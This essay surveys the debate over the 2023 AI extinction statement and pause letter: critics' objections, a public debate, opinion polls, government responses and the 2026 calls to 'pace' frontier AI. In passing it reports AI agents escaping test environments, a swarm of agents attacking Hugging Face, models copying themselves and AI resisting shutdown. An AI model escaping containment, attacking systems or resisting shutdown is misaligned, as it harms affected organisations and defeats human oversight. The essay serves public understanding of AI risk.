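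The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible. The story illustrates misalignment well, which may be why so many people believed it, but it is not evidence of how any real system behaved.

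### The distraction claim

The most common objection to the extinction statement, known here as the distraction claim, was that it drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, fraud, false information and exploited labour. Gebru had made a version of this objection to the pause letter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June, at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights, she called the talk of existential risk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

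Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, was among the critics in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). Torres argued in June that many people who warn of extinction worry mainly about losing a vast future population of digital beings, and care much less about the people AI harms today.

The editors of the scientific journal Nature took up the claim later that month. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* describes two ways talk of doomsday does damage. Such talk encourages countries to race for an all-powerful technology, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion while other communities are left out.

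*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), posted the day after the statement, also questions the urgency of the risk. It points out that the pandemic was still going on and that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It also argues that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once.

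Hendrycks had answered the distraction claim on the day of the statement. He wrote on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once, so "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'", as quoted in a CNN story published by KION. This is true in principle, but legislators with limited time still have to choose which hearings to hold.

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped write the statement and collect signatures for it, gave a fuller answer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present and future harms share causes. One is the alignment problem. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, with past spending as its measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Another shared cause is competition, which pushes companies to release systems before testing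 them properly. Outside audits and public oversight of computing power would therefore help with both kinds of harm, though they conceded that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. They also thought that twenty years, the upper end of Hinton's forecast for AI that broadly surpasses people, was little time to build global institutions.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded a research centre on existential risk, thought Nature's editors had ignored a basic rule of safety. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and he took this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the species from AI. Dismissing the danger would therefore require extremely strong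 evidence, which he thought Nature did not have.

Price considered the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything, because somebody can always imagine a tiny chance of catastrophe. He replied that the chances experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on how much one trusts those experts, who disagree widely. It also largely fails to answer Nature's main complaint, because talk about extinction could weaken regulation even if the risk is real.

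Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, looked for evidence that talk of extinction has the effects critics describe. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they found no sign that warnings of extinction had caused this, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned people to read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group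 read nothing. People in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely such outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was on the edge of statistical significance, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

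This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that frightening headlines make readers forget about bias and fraud. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on funding and legislation. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on two problems, and a parliament has limited time. A few headlines are also different from months of coverage, and the people who set budgets and agendas may respond to pressures that ordinary readers do not face.

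The early signs on funding were mildly reassuring. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million, slightly more than in 2021, and gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so Ford may have decided on these before the statement.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics also asked why companies would advertise that their own product might kill everyone. One answer was that the warning made the product sound powerful. The columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" helped Altman sell AI, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his point on the day of the statement.

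Another answer was that the companies wanted to shape the law. The Los Angeles Times noted that Facebook and other social media firms had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* added that competitors could use published research to copy ChatGPT, which gave the leading companies a reason to welcome rules that would burden newcomers. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate labs of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

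The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and wondered whether it was connected to AI companies' calls for regulation. The center's publicly known donors included Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which gave it about $5 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so there was some overlap between the people who worried about AI and the people who built it.

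The list of signatories is the main evidence against the charge. Most of them were academics who did not work for industry, according to Brauner and Chan, and more than 100 were professors of AI. They included Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and Martin Hellman, who won a Turing Award for his work on cryptography. Hinton had quit his job at Google before he signed. Some signatories may still have received research funding or consulting fees, but it is hard to see what most of them could sell by saying that AI might cause extinction.

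Self-interest therefore explains the extinction statement badly, though it may explain some of the companies' behaviour. Altman could sincerely fear superintelligence and also prefer regulation that suited OpenAI. The other side had interests too. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its language models to researchers, and strict licensing would have threatened that strategy, but this does not make LeCun wrong.

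### LeCun and Ng

LeCun objected mainly on technical grounds. He wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. Until somebody had a basic design for AI as intelligent as a dog, he thought it premature to discuss how to make it safe. According to New Humanist, he put the chance of doom below that of an asteroid strike.

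He argued that large language models were a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have little grasp of the physical world and little ability to plan. He proposed a different design, which he called objective-driven AI, that would learn a model of the world, largely from video, and use it to predict the results of its actions. It would choose the actions that best met its objectives, including built-in "guardrails" against harming people. He also thought that a wish to dominate comes from human evolution and does not follow from intelligence.

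The usual reply to this last argument is Hinton's point that an AI could seek control as a subgoal, without any wish to dominate. The guardrails also raise the original problem again, because engineers would have to define harm well enough that a very capable planner could not find a loophole.

Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team and the online school Coursera, disagreed with the signatories. He wrote on Twitter that the existential risks to large parts of humanity he thought of were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would be a key part of the solution to them. He therefore wanted AI development to go faster. In June he nevertheless discussed AI's risks with Hinton, and they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had.

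*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter on the website of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that people keep warning about AI partly because they have already called it dangerous and feel obliged to stay consistent. The letter concedes that motives are hard to guess and that arguing about particular policies is better. Ng's case for speed is plausible for medicine or climate research, but it assumes that the systems built for this work will stay under control, which the signatories doubted.

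Both men were right that GPT-4 was far from being able to overpower anyone, and Bengio had said much the same. Models have since become much more capable. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that about half the time, public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The argument that it was too early to think about safety has held up less well than the argument about design.

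### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote an early web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June. He argued that intelligence is behind nearly everything good that people have made, so machines that add to it will improve nearly everything. He predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, and that scientists, doctors and leaders would have expert assistants.

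He then tried to explain the fear by comparing it to American Prohibition. Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers supported the ban because they profited from selling liquor illegally. He thought AI had its own Baptists, who truly expected doom, and its own bootleggers, executives who wanted regulators to protect them from start-ups and free software. In his view, the bootleggers usually win. He wanted large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could, without special protection from government, and open-source AI to spread freely. He thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI.

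He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also argued that the believers' theory was unscientific because they could not say what would prove it false.

The step from "not alive" to "no goals" is the weakest in the essay. A chess program is not alive, but it reliably works towards checkmate and gets round its opponent's attempts to stop it. The argument for existential risk depends only on goals of this kind. Andreessen could have argued that language models do not pursue even these goals, or that people will always be able to switch them off, but he would have needed evidence about how the systems work. His complaint about testing is better, because nobody can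 safely test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, although researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a system resists being shut down.

Andreessen's description of bootleggers, people who profit from a policy that others support sincerely, also applies to him. His firm invested in AI start-ups, so he stood to profit from the light regulation he recommended.

### The Munk Debate

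On 22 June, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, held a debate before a paying audience in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, against it.

Much of the evening's debate was about how likely a danger must be to count as a threat. Tegmark argued that his opponents had to show that the risk was practically zero, since nobody would accept even a small chance of extinction. Mitchell replied that people can imagine all sorts of disasters, but that a threat needs evidence behind it. She considered the usual scenarios incoherent, because they feature a machine clever enough to outwit humanity but too stupid to understand what people want. In a 2024 El País interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did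 not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". But it is possible to understand what people want without caring about their values, as a skilled fraudster does with a victim.

LeCun compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers made extremely reliable through years of careful work. He expected them to do the same for AI and not to release unsafe systems. Bengio and Tegmark answered that nobody yet knew how to control an AI system smarter than people, and that competing companies might not wait to find out. The comparison is only partly helpful, because engineers learned from jet engines that failed on test stands and in crashes, and Yudkowsky had said that people would not be able to learn from failures this way with superintelligence.

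Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. The Munk Debates award victory to the side whose share of the vote grows, so LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won.

A shift of three percentage points could come from a few dozen people changing their minds in a hall of a thousand, or from some people voting only once. The audience had bought tickets for a debate about AI, so it was not a sample of any wider public. A yes could mean that extinction was likely or only that it was possible, so the vote does not show how worried the audience was.

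## What the public thought and what governments did, from April 2023 on

From April 2023, pollsters surveyed a much broader range of people than the Munk Debate's audience. The share of American adults who seemed worried about AI ranged from 4% to 61%, depending on the question.

### The polls of spring 2023

YouGov asked about a pause soon after the pause letter came out, using three different wordings, and 58% to 61% of respondents were in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, asked again later in April. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, whereas YouGov had mentioned more than 1,000 in one version. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The more neutral wording may explain the difference, though 60% were in favour in a YouGov version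 that also included an opposing view.

In May, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos followed with a poll, which Reuters reported in *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*. Rethink Priorities polled again in June, three days after the extinction statement.

| Poll in 2023 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | Support a pause on some AI development | 58–61% |
| YouGov, April | Concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
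| Rethink Priorities, April (2,444 adults) | Support a pause | 51% |
| Same poll | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Same poll | The same within 50 years | 22% |
| Same poll | AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% (nuclear war 42%) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 9–15 May (4,415 adults) | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June (2,407 adults) | Agree with the extinction statement | 59% |

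These results are less contradictory than they look. Someone can be "concerned" about an outcome because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so YouGov's 46% does not measure how many people expected it. The 4% is low partly because people had to choose a single cause, so it leaves out anyone who thought AI quite likely to kill everyone but nuclear war slightly likelier.

The Reuters/Ipsos question covered risks of any size at any date, but journalists reported the answer as a stronger claim. Reuters' own headline described AI as threatening humanity's future, without "could", and The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023) used similar wording.

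People could also agree with the extinction statement without thinking extinction likely. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a further survey, in which researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, often climate change. About 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. One person said they had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed since then.

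Most Americans already wanted AI regulated before the alarm began. A Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022 found that 82% supported government regulation. In January 2023 Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency for AI like the one that approves drugs, and in April Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour of a nearly identical proposal. The rise could reflect the spring's news, but the two polls used different samples and methods.

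Wording mattered even more when pollsters asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. In Monmouth's poll, 9% of respondents expected more good, compared with 48% in Rethink Priorities' April poll. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer choices.

### Three headlines from one question

In June, Rethink Priorities asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

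If five people answered 1%, 1%, 15%, 30% and 83%, they would produce these three figures, with a mean of 26%, a median of 15% and a most common answer of 1%. If the most worried person had said 33% instead of 83%, the mean would have dropped to 16% and the other two figures would not have changed. In the real poll, a few very high answers pulled up the mean in the same way.

A newspaper could therefore have accurately reported that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction, that half of them put it at 15% or less, that their most common answer is 1%, or that 13% see no chance at all. A reader who saw only one of these figures would have come away with a poor idea of public opinion. The median is the best single figure here, but people rarely think precisely about small probabilities, and the researchers warned that the answers could depend heavily on how they asked the question.

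People did not worry much about extinction from day to day. In April, 72% said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. In June, after Hinton's resignation, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, 68% said so. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no change.

### The polls of autumn 2026

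Americans sounded much more worried in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

This figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's 46% from 2023, which is 27 points lower. It is easier to be concerned about something that could potentially threaten survival than about the end of the human race, and the two pollsters use different methods. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison because it gives figures on concern about the end of humanity for both years. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and was essentially unchanged among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%.

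In 2023, worry about AI was, if anything, slightly more common on the right. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's voters saw a risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. The question was about speed, so that answer covers people worried about jobs or data centres as well as those who fear extinction.

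No question exactly matches the 2023 pause questions either. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Some who chose "slow down" might have supported a six-month pause if that had been the only proposal. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

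General opinion of AI was poor by then. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. Extinction was not necessarily the main reason. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Very few people protested over AI risk in 2023. In May, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht to campaign for a pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. PauseAI held its first protest that month, when a handful of supporters gathered outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group protested again in November at Britain's AI summit, and in May 2024 it organised demonstrations in several countries.

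### Washington

On 4 April 2023, a week after the pause letter came out, Biden discussed AI with his science advisers. When a reporter asked whether the technology was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen, but it could be. He also said companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and Biden dropped in to tell them their work had enormous potential and enormous danger. The same day, the administration announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes, a public test of language models at a hackers' conference, and plans for draft rules on the government's own use of AI. Officials had very likely begun preparing most of this before the pause letter. They had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October,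 and a federal standards agency had issued a guide to managing AI risks in January. ChatGPT's success was reason enough to call the meeting, and the official account lists risks to safety, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democracy but does not mention extinction.

The voluntary commitments of 21 July show the alarm's influence more clearly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have people inside and outside their companies test their models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The tests were to cover bias and discrimination, but also whether a model could copy itself, a danger Altman had raised in the Senate, or help people develop biological weapons. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. This threshold was close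 to the one in the pause letter, but companies could exceed it as long as they ran the tests, and there was no penalty for breaking a promise.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 legally required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

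After months of talks with experts, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, announced in mid-April that he was working on rules for AI. On 21 June he presented his SAFE Innovation Framework, named for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. It set out aims but included no draft law. Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings would be too slow, so he invited company heads, researchers and campaigners to a series of private forums that autumn. One of the last, in December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". The forums led to a list of recommendations in May 2024, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety from them.

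### London

The British government changed its approach the most. On 29 March, the day the pause letter reached the press, it published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed no new law or regulator. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own fields.

Eight weeks later, on 24 May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. In a joint statement afterwards, they said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". A week after the meeting, Sunak responded to the extinction statement by assuring people that the government was looking at it very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would hold the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. Five days later he announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind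 had agreed to give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research.

Ministers had already given £100 million in April to a planned taskforce on large AI models, largely so that Britain would have its own expertise in the technology. On 18 June they appointed Hogarth to lead it, two months after his article on "God-like AI". Under him, it concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. It later became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The alarm seems to have influenced the taskforce's work more than the decision to create it.

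The summit would have been less likely without the alarm. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to keep studying the risks together but did not agree to limit what anyone could build. Sunak also had political reasons for holding the summit, since he wanted Britain to lead in a new industry after leaving the EU.

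### Brussels and the United Nations

On 14 June the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. News reports often mentioned the vote together with the extinction statement, but the European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021. The Act sorted uses of AI by risk, banned a few and set requirements for others, such as software that ranks job applicants. The June vote settled Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

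Parliament added rules for large general-purpose models that the Commission had not proposed. Their makers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, and makers of systems such as ChatGPT would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. ChatGPT's popularity is a more obvious cause than the pause letter, since member states had already started discussing such models in 2022, but the letter had some effect too. On 17 April, twelve members working on the Act answered it with an open letter that shared some of its concerns, called parts of it alarmist and asked for a world summit on AI. The preamble of the final Act lists models that copy themselves and trouble keeping AI aligned with human intent among the risks to consider. Neither risk was in the 2021 proposal.

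António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, responded directly to the extinction statement on 12 June, telling reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" and that the world had to take them seriously. Like the Daily Mail, he treated the two risks as equally large. He said he would favour an international AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model that Altman and his co-founders had proposed three weeks earlier, but that only member states could create one. By December 2026 member states had set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can inspect a laboratory.

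### What became of the pause

No major lab stopped training in 2023. On 10 May, six weeks into the six-month pause that the open letter had called for, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July Musk, who had signed the letter, introduced his new AI company, xAI.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The pause letter had asked for at least six months, whereas the statement set no end date but left companies free to train anything short of superintelligence. Hinton, who had thought a pause unrealistic in 2023, signed the statement, but Altman, Amodei and Musk did not.

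In 2026 the AI companies began to talk about slowing down. Anthropic argued on 4 June that everyone would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

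On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improved their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

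1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman and Musk backed the essay within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said publicly that OpenAI would accept similar outside oversight. Musk wrote "Dario is right" above a quotation from the essay. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Hassabis joined them that evening, saying the direction was correct but the details needed work.

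Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) describes all this as a call for "a pause". But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back of the car.

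Amodei also wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for alignment research, but a weaker one to the rest of the pause letter. Its signatories also wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up outside audits, and Amodei's own first step is a form of outside audit.

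The suspicion that AI companies were acting out of self-interest also returned. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". McKay (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that none of the three steps would slow AI development much by itself. Amodei had listed stronger international agreements, up to a full pause, which he supported but thought unlikely. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump opposed any slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage.

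By November Amodei sounded more firmly opposed to pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asked instead for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the most advanced AI and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely.
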